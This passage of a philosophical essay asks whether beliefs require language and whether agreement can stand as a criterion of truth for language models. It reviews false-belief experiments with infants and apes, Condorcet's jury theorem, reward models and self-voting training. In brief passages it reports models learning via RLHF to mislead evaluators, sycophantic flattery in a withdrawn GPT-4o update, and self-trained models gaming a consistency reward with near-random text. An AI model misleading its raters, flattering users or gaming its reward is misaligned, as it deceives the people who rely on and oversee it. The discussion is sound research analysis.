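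Davidson could reply that Sally's mistake is easier to recognise than one's own. The story states where the marble is, so the model only has to compare Sally's belief with another sentence in the same text. When the model is wrong about the capital of Burundi, it may have no such sentence to compare its answer with. If a user supplies one, the model can apply the same distinction to its earlier answer, but it still has to decide whether the user is right.

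## Whether animals and infants have beliefs without language

Psychologists first told young children stories like the one about Sally's marble. They later turned these stories into puppet scenes and films to test infants and apes that can't follow a spoken story. The results bear on both steps of Davidson's argument, that a believer must have the concept of belief and that only a creature with language can have that concept.

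Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, thinks the evidence refutes him. Much depends on what "concept of belief" means, and she distinguishes three readings.

| Reading | What a creature with the concept can do |
|---|---|
| Robust | Understand that others may have false beliefs, well enough to pass a false-belief test |
| Intermediate | Attribute to itself or others states that represent the world, without meeting all the robust conditions |
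| Deflationary | Grasp that the world may differ from how one takes it to be |

Roskies argues that Davidson's argument is unsound because at least one of its two steps is false on each reading of "concept of belief". She thinks it seems convincing because people shift between readings. The first step, that having beliefs requires the concept of belief, is plausible if the concept is only some sense that things may not be as they seem. The second, that having the concept requires language, is plausible if it is the full adult concept. But the two steps support his conclusion only if the phrase means the same thing in both.

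In her published commentary on Roskies's original paper, Ulrike Pompe-Alama suggested that experiencing thoughts as inner speech misleads people, Davidson included, into supposing that thought depends on language. Roskies (2015) disagreed in her reply, *Thought, Language, and Inner Speech*, and traced Davidson's view to his theory of interpretation. She seems right, since Davidson himself denied that thinking is silent speech. But interpretation doesn't obviously require speech either. Roskies had pointed out in the original paper that Davidson would attribute beliefs to a person who stayed silent, so he needs a separate reason not to attribute them to a dog.

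Roskies also agreed with Pompe-Alama that her own case is largely empirical and so only as strong as the findings behind it. Some of those findings have since come into doubt.

### The robust reading: understanding false beliefs

Most children pass the standard false-belief test from about the age of four. *Actions do not speak louder than words* describes this result as highly robust after decades of research. Younger children usually answer that Sally will look where the marble really is. But a three-year-old can say that she thinks the ball is under the bed, and crawl under the bed to get it. Roskies finds it hard to deny that such a child has beliefs. If the child does have beliefs, a believer doesn't need the robust concept, and Davidson's first step is false on this reading.

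Some psychologists think that younger children have the concept but fail the test because it demands too much language and self-control. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), in *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*, therefore tried a test without words. An actor hid a toy in a green box near a yellow one. In one condition, the toy then moved into the yellow box while a closed door blocked her view. She came back and reached into one of the boxes. Infants tend to look longer at what they don't expect, and these infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, even though the toy was there.

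Three other conditions varied which box the actor should have had in mind and whether she was right. Onishi and Baillargeon tested 56 infants, seven for each combination of belief and reach. In all four conditions, the infants looked longer when the actor's reach didn't match her belief. If her belief had made no difference to them, a pattern this strong would have occurred by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments.

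The infants might only have expected people to search for a thing where they last saw it, which doesn't require any idea of belief. Onishi and Baillargeon favored the view that the infants did have some idea of belief, partly because infants in their other experiments could predict where an actor would search when she had to infer where the toy was.

Roskies doesn't have to settle when children acquire the robust concept. If 15-month-olds have it, they have it with very little language, so Davidson's second step is false. If children acquire it only at four, they have beliefs before they have the concept, so his first step is false.

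The infants' success now looks doubtful. In another well-known test, from 2007, Victoria Southgate and colleagues recorded where two-year-olds looked before an actor reached for an object that had moved without her knowledge. Seventeen of 20 looked first towards the place where she should have expected it. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* reports that 160 children aged 25 months, given the same test, showed no sign of anticipating actions based on beliefs. Even in a practice trial, only 54 per cent of the children who remained after other exclusions correctly anticipated the actor's reach, so the test may not measure anticipation very well.

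Related experiments have had similar results. In one analysis in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, 28 of 58 two-year-olds looked first at the correct door, about as many as expected by chance. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind a Real and Robust Phenomenon?* describes a large attempt to replicate four anticipatory-looking tests, only one of which replicated reliably. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tried four measures on 66 two-year-olds and could not reproduce the earlier results for anticipatory looking or spontaneous communication.

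Results based on looking times, the measure that Onishi and Baillargeon used, have also been hard to replicate. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2018), in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands*, found no evidence from looking times that infants use false beliefs to predict behaviour, although two tests in which children help an adult gave results like the original ones. Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy (2018) add that most of the positive results came from a handful of laboratories. These failures weaken the case against Davidson's second step on the robust reading, but not the case against his first, because the three-year-old under the bed still seems to have beliefs.

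Apes have also done well on a test of this kind. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues tracked the eyes of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans as they watched films. In one film, a person in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while a man watched. After the man left, the costumed figure moved to the other haystack and then ran away. The man came back with a stick to hit the haystack where he thought the figure was hiding. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as he approached, 20 looked first at the one where he had seen the figure hide. In a second film, about a hidden stone, 17 of 22 apes looked first where the character should have expected the stone to be.

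The second result is stronger than the first, because chance alone would produce a result like the first in about one in ten experiments. The apes weren't simply looking at the hidden object, because it was no longer in either place by the time they looked. But the researchers adapted their method from Southgate's, which has since failed with children. Until someone understands why, it is risky to conclude much from the apes' success.

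Adults who learned a language late provide better evidence about the robust concept. Deaf children in Nicaragua began to create a new sign language when schools for them opened in the late 1970s, and later pupils made it richer. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that adults who had grown up with its early form used few signs for mental states and did badly on a false-belief test that required very little language. In the two years after the test, some of them began using more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

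This supports Davidson's idea that people get the robust concept through language, but it counts against his claim that they need that concept to have beliefs. Davidson thought that the ability to think develops by degrees, so someone might say that a three-year-old is only on the way to having beliefs. It would be very hard to say the same of adults with many years of practical and social experience. However, these adults had a language, so they don't show that someone without one could have beliefs.

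Some people with aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still reason. Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported in 2000 on a man with severe aphasia who had lost most of his grammar but could still reason about causes and pass false-belief tests. In 2005 Varley and colleagues described three men who could no longer use word order to work out who did what to whom in a sentence, but who still knew that swapping the numbers in a subtraction changes the answer.

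These men apparently didn't need to form sentences to reason. But they had all spoken normally for years before their injuries, and Davidson never claimed that each thought needs a sentence. He could say that they had acquired the concept of belief as speakers and kept it. The cases are stronger evidence against the idea that people think in English or Spanish than against Davidson's view.

### The intermediate reading: tracking what others know

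Roskies considers two forms of the ability to attribute mental states to others: a weaker form, which a creature might have without being able to cope with false beliefs, and a stronger form, the ability to attribute beliefs in particular. As evidence of the weaker form, she cites an experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, in which low-ranking chimpanzees went for food when a dominant animal couldn't see it. If having beliefs requires only this much insight into others, chimpanzees meet the requirement without language. Roskies acknowledged in 2015 that there was no compelling evidence of the stronger form in other animals, and she relied largely on Onishi and Baillargeon's study of infants, so the failed replications have weakened this part of her argument most.

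Infants may not treat a belief as belonging to one person. Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois (2020), in *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals*, used the classic looking-time test but switched the actor. The 16-month-olds attributed the first actor's belief about where a toy was to a newcomer who had no reason to share it. An adult who understood beliefs wouldn't do this.

A much larger project, ManyBabies 2, has since tested whether toddlers distinguish knowledge from ignorance. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. In the films they watched, a mouse ran through a forked tunnel, hid in a box near one exit and then moved to a box near the other. A bear chasing the mouse either saw all this or was away. The bear then entered the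 tunnel, and the picture froze for four seconds while the researchers recorded which exit participants watched.

*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) includes the full results. When the bear knew where the mouse was, adults directed about 58 per cent of their looking at the exits to the one nearest the mouse, compared with about 38 per cent when the bear didn't know. Toddlers unexpectedly looked at that exit more when the bear didn't know (about 66 per cent) than when it did (about 56 per cent).

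The toddlers might not understand the difference between knowledge and ignorance, or the film might have been too hard to follow. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults looked back and forth between the two animals about 2.5 times on average, and toddlers only about 1.3 times, so perhaps many toddlers didn't notice whether the bear was watching. They may also have found it easier to remember where the mouse went when the bear was away. These results don't show that two-year-olds have no beliefs of their own about where the mouse is. The experiment doesn't test false beliefs, which the project plans to study later.

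Knowledge may be easier to track than belief, because people can believe something false but can only know what is true. *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies* sorts experiments by this distinction and finds that the replicable evidence mostly concerns knowledge. This may also explain why the helping tests replicated, since Powell and colleagues note that children could pass some tests by tracking only what someone does or doesn't know.

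For Davidson, there is an important difference between tracking what a rival knows and representing the rival as wrong. A chimpanzee can do the first without the second, by using its own picture of where the food is and leaving out whatever the rival hasn't seen. The well-supported findings therefore show that some creatures attribute mental states without language, but not that they grasp the contrast between belief and truth that Davidson had in mind.

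### The deflationary reading: noticing a mismatch

Roskies thinks the deflationary reading fits Davidson's words best, because he links the concept of belief to objective truth and to surprise. Her evidence is also simplest on this reading. In a 1992 experiment by Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw a toy go behind a screen and then a second toy follow it. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Researchers have found similar reactions in monkeys.

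According to Roskies, an infant who reacts like this compares what it expected with what it sees and gives priority to what it sees. She takes this to be, in essence, a recognition that beliefs can fail to match the world. But a comparison can happen without such recognition. When a man walking downstairs in the dark expects one more step than there is, his foot lands too soon and his legs may adjust before he has any thought about what he believed, which is the kind of thought Davidson's coin example requires.

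The infants' long looks could be more like what the man's legs did than like his later thought that he had miscounted. If so, Wynn's experiment does not refute Davidson's second step. Davidson would then have to explain why a creature needs this further thought to have had an expectation.

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues gave chimpanzees evidence about which of two places contained food, let them choose, and then gave them evidence for the other place. The chimpanzees tended to keep their first choice if the new evidence was weaker and change it if the new evidence was stronger, which is more impressive than looking longer. In the hardest experiment, the researchers showed them that the original evidence was misleading.

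*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a talk on this research, describes a version with 22 chimpanzees. Some chose a place because they had seen what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it. Others chose because they had heard a rattle, and the experimenter showed them a stone. In the comparison conditions, she revealed a clear screen or a leaf, neither of which explained away the evidence. The chimpanzees switched their choice significantly more often after seeing the picture or the stone, and it made no difference whether they had relied on sight or hearing.

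The picture is close to a test of whether the animals can tell appearance from reality. The animals got no new evidence that the other place had food. They learned only that their reason for choosing the first was a bad one. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees evaluate evidence "metacognitively", meaning that they think about the grounds for their own beliefs. The question is whether the chimpanzees reflect on evidence or only respond to it. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* points out that an amoeba following chemical signals towards food also responds to evidence in some sense, but doesn't reflect on it.

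A small calculation shows why they might not have to. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be in either of two boxes. Suppose also that box 1 has a one-in-five chance of containing a stone, whichever box the apple is in, and that either object would rattle. If box 1 rattles, the probability that the apple is in it rises from 0.5 to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

If the stone then turns up in box 1, the box would have rattled with or without the apple, so the probability that the apple is there falls back to 0.5. Even a faint sign of food in box 2 now makes it the better choice. The calculation is only about apples, stones and boxes, so a chimpanzee whose expectations changed in this way would switch boxes without thinking about its earlier belief.

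Davidson would probably have welcomed this explanation, since he thought that animals could learn and adapt without grasping the contrast between belief and truth. But if the explanation is right, the chimpanzee takes the apple to be in one box for some reason, and stops doing so when the reason fails. Most people would call that a belief. The chimpanzee is then evidence against Davidson's first step if it does this without the concept of belief, and against his second if it uses the concept.

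He can't dismiss this evidence by insisting that none of these states is a belief because the chimpanzee doesn't understand that it could be wrong. That would repeat the first step of his argument, which is the step the evidence counts against.

### What could show a grasp of error without speech

It is unclear what Davidson could accept as evidence that an animal understands error, but a pattern of behaviour should count. Speech is itself a kind of behaviour. A man who says "I thought there was a coin in my pocket, but I was wrong" shows that he understands error only if he means what he says, since a parrot could make the same sounds. Other people judge whether he means it from what he says and does on many occasions, so it would be unfair to ask an animal to prove its understanding with a single act.

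Checking before acting would be part of such a pattern. Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter reported in 2001 that apes were more likely to look into tubes before choosing one if they hadn't seen where the food went. This suggests that they respond to a gap in their information. Checking alone isn't enough, because an animal could look around whenever it hesitates, without thinking that it might be mistaken.

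Responding to disagreement would be another part. Davidson thought that the idea of objective truth requires a second speaker, but Roskies asks why the two creatures have to speak rather than act together. The talk on chimpanzees describes a relevant experiment, again with 22 animals, in which a chimpanzee chose a place and a competitor then chose the other one. The chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had looked at evidence, but not always what the evidence was. It changed its mind more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only the chimpanzee did.

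This resembles the case where Alice and Bob disagree about a coin, but the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043). The chimpanzee may also have used the competitor's choice as a clue to where the food was, much as it used the rattle, without thinking that either of them was wrong.

More convincing evidence would connect an animal's own mistake with someone else's. Fumihiro Kano and colleagues, including Krupenye, came fairly close to providing this in 2019. They let apes learn firsthand whether a barrier was opaque or see-through, although both kinds looked the same from a distance. The apes then watched a film in which an object moved while a person was behind such a barrier. Only apes that had experienced the opaque barrier tended to expect the person to search in the wrong place. Both groups saw the same film, so a rule about people's visible movements can't explain the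 difference. But this experiment also relied on anticipatory looking.

A picture of an apple could help test whether a chimpanzee understands that a belief can be false. Suppose the chimpanzee sees what looks like an apple through blurry glass, discovers that it is only a picture and stops looking for food there. A competitor then gets the same blurry view but doesn't find out that it is a picture. If the chimpanzee regularly let the competitor go for the picture while it took the real food elsewhere, and did the same when the misleading evidence was a sound, it would be treating evidence that had misled it as now misleading another animal. That seems to be most of what it means to grasp that a belief can be false. ScienceAlert quotes Schleihauf as saying that reflective reasoning involves being "really aware why you hold certain beliefs". Passing this test would require a little more, because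 the chimpanzee would also have to use its own case to understand another's.

A sceptic could always find a rule that connects what the chimpanzee has seen with what it does, just as one could for a person's use of the word "wrong". If Davidson rejected every pattern of wordless behaviour for this reason, he would have to explain why it doesn't also rule out patterns of speech. He couldn't simply answer that speech expresses beliefs, because the dispute is about which behaviour does that.

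Davidson might reply that no wordless behaviour could ever show a grasp of the contrast between belief and truth, because that contrast can only be drawn in words. No experiment could then refute his second step, but only because he had made language part of what he means by the concept. His first step would become much harder to accept, because it would imply that nobody can believe there is an apple in the box without a concept that only speakers can have. He would need a reason for this that doesn't come from the definition. He could no longer appeal to surprise, as he did in *Rational Animals*, since a creature can show surprise without words.

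## Whether agreement can serve as a criterion of truth

A text-only model can't check a claim by looking, the way a chimpanzee can look inside a box to see whether it holds an apple. But its answers can match other answers: those in its training text, those that human raters approve of, those it gives when asked again, and those of other models. Shanahan named agreement with other language users as an external criterion of truth, though he denied that a bare model could apply it.

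People appeal to agreement for different reasons. Some philosophers think truth consists in it. Wittgenstein thought people couldn't share a language without it. In everyday life, agreement is usually just evidence. If three strangers all point the same way to the station, it is probably that way.

### Truth as what a community agrees on

According to consensus theories, a statement is true if the members of a community agree on it, or would agree under good enough conditions. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that such a theory suits chatbots. They start from Robert Brandom's inferentialism, which explains what a sentence means by its role in reasoning. Someone who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda commits herself to the claim that Rwanda is north of Burundi, and loses the right to say that Burundi is north of Rwanda. Speakers keep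 track of one another's commitments, a practice Brandom calls scorekeeping. This account does not require a speaker to have had any contact with Burundi.

Arai and Tsugawa think that a model without senses has no use for truth as correspondence to facts. But human raters reward some of its answers and penalise others, much as members of a community correct someone who says what she shouldn't. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that the shared practice of people and chatbots establishes which of a chatbot's answers are correct. They extend this conclusion to models that rate each other's answers with no people involved.

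One of Arai and Tsugawa's own examples suggests that their theory can count a false sentence as true. Suppose someone replaced "Apples are red" with "Apples are rainbow-colored" throughout a model's training text. The model would probably come to say that apples are rainbow-colored, and Arai and Tsugawa infer that nothing guarantees that the model is connected with the world. But if the raters also approved of the sentence, Arai and Tsugawa's theory would seem to make it true, although anyone could see that it was false by looking at an apple.

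Real communities make such mistakes too. In the early 1980s most doctors agreed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers, but Barry Marshall and Robin Warren traced most ulcers to a bacterium. A consensus theorist can reply that truth is what investigators would agree on in the end, as the American philosopher Charles Peirce suggested. On this view the doctors could be wrong despite agreeing, but raters' present approval doesn't make a language model's answer true either. And investigators would reach the right view about ulcers by examining stomachs, so their eventual agreement would depend on a criterion other than agreement.

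Inferentialists don't have to accept a consensus theory. Arai and Tsugawa also adopt Brandom's view that calling a statement true expresses one's own commitment to it. On that view, Marshall could have said in 1982, "Everyone agrees that stress causes ulcers, but it isn't true." If "true" meant "agreed", he would have contradicted himself.

### Agreement as a condition of sharing a language

In section 241 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a critic asking whether he means that human agreement decides what is true and false. He answers that what people say is true or false, and that they agree in the language they use. This is agreement "not in opinions, but rather in form of life". In section 242 he adds that communication requires agreement in judgements as well as in definitions. He compares this with measurement, where describing a method is different from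 stating a result, but we wouldn't call something measuring unless its results were fairly constant.

Suppose Alice and Bob measure a table with the same tape and get two metres, then five, then one. If this happened with every table and every tape, there would be no such thing as measuring a table. But tapes usually give consistent results, so Alice and Bob don't decide how long this table is. Similarly, they must agree on many simple uses of "south" before they can disagree about whether Burundi is south of Rwanda. Davidson also denied that agreement makes statements true, but he gave it a comparable role in determining what people are talking about.

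Shanahan seems to mean this kind of agreement when he says that Bob's ways of checking rely on "agreed criteria external to ourselves". Alice and Bob's agreement that an atlas could show Bob to be wrong doesn't determine what the atlas shows. Chatbots follow people's use of words closely enough that this background agreement rarely breaks down in conversation. But people who give opposite answers about Burundi share it too, so it can't show which of them is right.

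### How much a majority is worth

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a majority is good evidence. Suppose that *n* judges, an odd number, each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, and that one judge's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

where *k* runs over every whole number from just above n/2 up to *n*, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*. With 101 judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. With more than two possible answers, the right one must be more popular than any single wrong one.

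Real judges often make the same mistakes because they went to the same schools or read the same newspaper. Let ρ be the correlation between any two judges, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. The share of judges who are right then varies from question to question as much as it would with a smaller number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

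For 101 judges and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent judges is about 3.3. More judges would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. A majority of three independent judges of this quality is right only about 65 per cent of the time.

The formula is a rough guide, because the pattern of shared errors also affects how often the majority is right. If 100 of the 101 judges copy the other one on 30 per cent of questions, and all of them judge independently on the rest, the correlation is again 0.3, but the majority is right about 87 per cent of the time.

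### The people who wrote the text

Shanahan points out that a language model is a model of text that an enormous population produced together, so it doesn't answer as an average person would and can show what he calls wisdom-of-the-crowd effects. In the invented corpus, three authors in four put Burundi south of Rwanda and the rest put Uganda there. A chatbot that draws its answers at random from the model's probabilities will answer "Uganda" a quarter of the time. One that always takes the most likely answer in effect holds a vote among the authors, so it will answer "Burundi" and be right every time, although a quarter of them were wrong.

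Condorcet's conditions suggest when this vote is likely to be right. People who know nothing about central Africa seldom write about its borders, which raises the average accuracy of those who do. But authors copy from each other. If a hundred travel websites take their geography from one gazetteer, training treats them as a hundred separate sources, although only one person did the research. People also repeat myths because they enjoy them, whether or not anyone has checked them.

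This fits Krestnikov's finding that training generally filters out scattered errors better than systematic ones. Frequency in text is therefore good evidence of truth when authors make unrelated mistakes but not when they share one, and counting sentences doesn't show which is the case.

### The people who rate the answers

Developers can also make a model agree with people by asking raters to choose between answers. They then train a second network, called a reward model, to give each answer a score *r*, and adjust the language model to produce answers with high scores. For each pair of answers, the reward model's loss is

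loss = − log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d)). If the preferred answer scores two points more than the other, the loss is about 0.13, and if it scores two points less, the loss is about 2.13. As in ordinary pretraining, no term refers to truth.

Shanahan imagines training a model from scratch in this way, with an enormous number of raters and a vast amount of time. At first the raters see only random tokens. When a fragment such as "the cat" occasionally appears, they favour it, and such fragments become more common. The model goes on to produce phrases, then sentences, and eventually becomes about as capable as one trained on text. Shanahan uses the example to argue that how developers produce a model matters less than what the finished model is like.

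The imaginary model in this example learns everything it knows from approval, so what it learns depends on how its raters choose between answers. If they look up Burundi in an atlas first, the model learns from their approval what the atlas shows, but it learns to sound confident if they choose whichever answer sounds more confident.

Raters may also agree only because they are following the same instructions. In another of Shanahan's examples, developers tell raters to prefer politically neutral descriptions of a controversial politician called Boris Frump, and the model learns to call him "a well-known politician". If a thousand of these raters approve of the description, that is little more evidence that it is true than if one does.

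*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) shows that human judgements can be consistent without being accurate. In one experiment, people saw pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and judged which was more likely to be the man's. Their answers were perfectly consistent but right only 60 per cent of the time on the test set. A language model reached about 80 per cent without any human labels, so training it to agree with these people would have made it less accurate.

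In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), some of the same researchers had reported that training on human approval made models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about long passages and by 18.3 per cent on programming tasks.

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. A user who believes that Uganda is south of Rwanda may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees. If approval were the standard of correctness, the chatbot's answer would then be correct, even though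 Uganda is north of Rwanda.

### The model's own answers as votes

When developers have neither raters nor an answer key, they can check a model's answers against its own most common answer. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models problems without the answers, drew 64 answers to each problem, and treated the most common one as correct. They then rewarded answers that matched it through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

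The gains were large. One mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on a broader set of mathematics problems. But its score on GPQA, which contains very hard science questions, fell slightly, from 29.1 to 27.7 per cent.

It is surprising that this works, because at the start of training the vote picked the right answer to only 37 per cent of the AIME problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92 per cent of the individual rewards were still correct. If the right answer is 7 and the model gives 3, 3, 5, 8 and 12, the vote picks 3, so the two 3s are wrongly rewarded, but the other three answers rightly get no reward. The 92 per cent figure explains less than it seems to, because only about 13 per cent of the model's answers were right at the start, and a program that never gave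 a reward would have been correct nearly as often.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a better explanation. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many problems and applies the total to the whole network. A problem's own reward accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem, so wrong votes do harm only if many of them push the network in the same direction. In the five models tested, wrong votes pushed in directions about as unrelated to one another as random rewards did. In one batch, the vote was wrong on 76 problems, yet the combined change made the model more likely to answer correctly on 82 per cent of them.

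The jury theorem applies here too, with problems in place of judges. The formula for how pushes add up contains the same term, 1 + (B − 1)ρ, for a batch of B problems. Wilson and colleagues also found that reversing up to 30 per cent of true labels at random left the direction of learning intact, but reversing the same share by a common rule, aimed at the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, ruined it. They expect self-voting to fail on widely held misconceptions for the same reason.

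### When a model trains itself to agree

Self-voting may stop being useful even if it works at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on three collections of mathematics problems. Early in training, it worked about as well as training on the true answers. On the hardest collection, performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while a model trained on the true answers kept improving. The self-trained model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earned the full reward because all its answers matched.

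Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that training on majority votes helped only models with extra mathematical training. A more general model improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed towards a single output after about 500 steps. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that continued training of this kind drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is true.

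Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when the model's performance peaks, which developers can detect by testing it on a small set of problems with known answers. This is sensible, but the method was supposed to work without known answers.

Voting can also mislead when no training is involved. A model's answers to any one question are separate random draws, so they satisfy Condorcet's independence condition. But more draws only make it clearer which answer the model gives most often. If it gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60 per cent, a vote over 101 draws will be right about 2 per cent of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it examined.

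A model's agreement with itself is therefore a weak sign that it is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 draws for each question. Higher agreement went with higher accuracy, but the rank correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.59. In 77 per cent of cases on GPQA, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80 per cent of draws, and 48 per cent of those answers were wrong. A smaller version agreed with itself less often and was slightly more accurate overall. Newer models are far better at such questions, but Ding's results show that a model can be more consistent without being more accurate.

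### Consistency between different answers

Agreement among a model's answers to different questions can tell us more than repeated answers to one. Wen and colleagues had pretrained models label a large set of statements as true or false, and searched for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × Σ log P(label | statement, all the other labelled statements) − number of contradictions

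The sum is high if the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets how much this counts. The second part penalises contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct. Without this penalty, the search sometimes gave every statement the same label, which made the labels easy to predict but useless.

A model trained on the resulting labels was right 90.9 per cent of the time on a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 92.0 per cent when trained on the true labels. On mathematical solutions, the figures were 77.0 and 78.1 per cent. Before this training, the pretrained models often did no better than guessing.

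Logic alone can't explain these results. One of Wen and colleagues' examples pairs the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty with its reverse, and includes a similar pair about cheating on software tests. It is just as consistent to call lying and cheating more harmless as to call honesty and honest programming more harmless. The method selects the second answer because the pretrained model has learned from text how people use "harmless" and "true". For this reason, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the whole process, including pretraining, as partly supervised.

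The success on misconceptions suggests that a model learns more from text than how many people make a claim, perhaps because people who write about misconceptions often explain that these beliefs are false. The test is also several years old, and Wen and colleagues could not check whether the models had been trained on it, although they give reasons to doubt that this explains their results.

The method can find only distinctions that are already prominent in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that methods of this kind do much worse when another distinction is more prominent than truth. Mutual consistency is therefore a good way to recover what the people who wrote its training text knew,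 but it gives the model no separate access to the facts.

In all these methods, a program outside the network compares the answers or adds up the score. If agreement is a criterion of truth here, the whole system applies it, which fits Shanahan's view that only a whole system could have such a criterion.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Asking different models seems a better way to get independent opinions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by looking at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong.

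| Collection | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their makers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer have no publicly known connection, yet they gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

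The comparison with random errors probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. People who get an exam question wrong don't choose evenly among the wrong options either. But for someone counting votes, it makes no difference whether models share a mistake because they were trained on the same text or because the question is misleading.

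*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can limit a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the vote gave no way to tell which model that was. The best model is a demanding standard for the vote, because someone without the answers wouldn't know which model to trust.

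Shared errors also affect the common practice of using one model to grade others. As Kim and colleagues explain, the grader accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer when it would have got the question wrong. It therefore overrates models less accurate than itself and underrates better ones.

Letting models discuss a question may not make their agreement more reliable. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), groups of small models exchanged views on factual claims, and some reached confident agreement on false ones. The pattern of connections between the models made little difference to a group's final views. Discussion can correct a mistake if a participant has a good reason to object, but it also makes later votes depend on earlier ones.

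Sometimes, though, agreement between models reveals an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found seven questions on which at least 36 models chose the same answer, which was marked wrong. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. The models shared much of their training text, but that text presumably didn't contain the answer key's mistakes.

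### What one more voice adds

The value of another person's opinion depends on how likely they would have been to give it if it were false. Suppose Alice thinks it equally likely that Burundi is or isn't south of Rwanda. If it is, there is a 90 per cent chance that Bob would say so. If it isn't, there is a 10 per cent chance that he would still say it is. When Bob says Burundi is south of Rwanda, the odds that it is are multiplied by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, which makes the probability 90 per cent. If a second, independent friend who is just as reliable agrees, the odds are multiplied by 9 again, and the probability rises to nearly 99 per cent.

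Agreement from someone who only repeats what Bob said leaves the odds that Bob is right unchanged, because that person would have repeated a false answer just as readily. The same is true of a flatterer who agrees with whatever Alice suggests, and of a model that has learned to give one answer to every question. Agreement adds evidence only when the person or model has an independent way to learn the facts and can disagree when those facts support a different answer. Marshall and Warren met both conditions. Warren had seen bacteria in samples from patients' stomachs, while the many doctors who blamed stress for ulcers had largely learned that explanation from the same teachers and textbooks.

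Bob and BOT both tell Alice that the country south of Rwanda is Burundi. If she is worried that Bob has mixed up two neighbouring countries, BOT's answer is useful because the people who wrote its training text didn't rely on his memory. It is much less useful if she is worried about a mistake that Bob could have read in the same sort of text. Alice can ask Bob how he learned his geography and look up any source he mentions. BOT has only what the writers of its training text wrote about how they got their information.

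## Whether tools, sensors and tests give a model an external criterion

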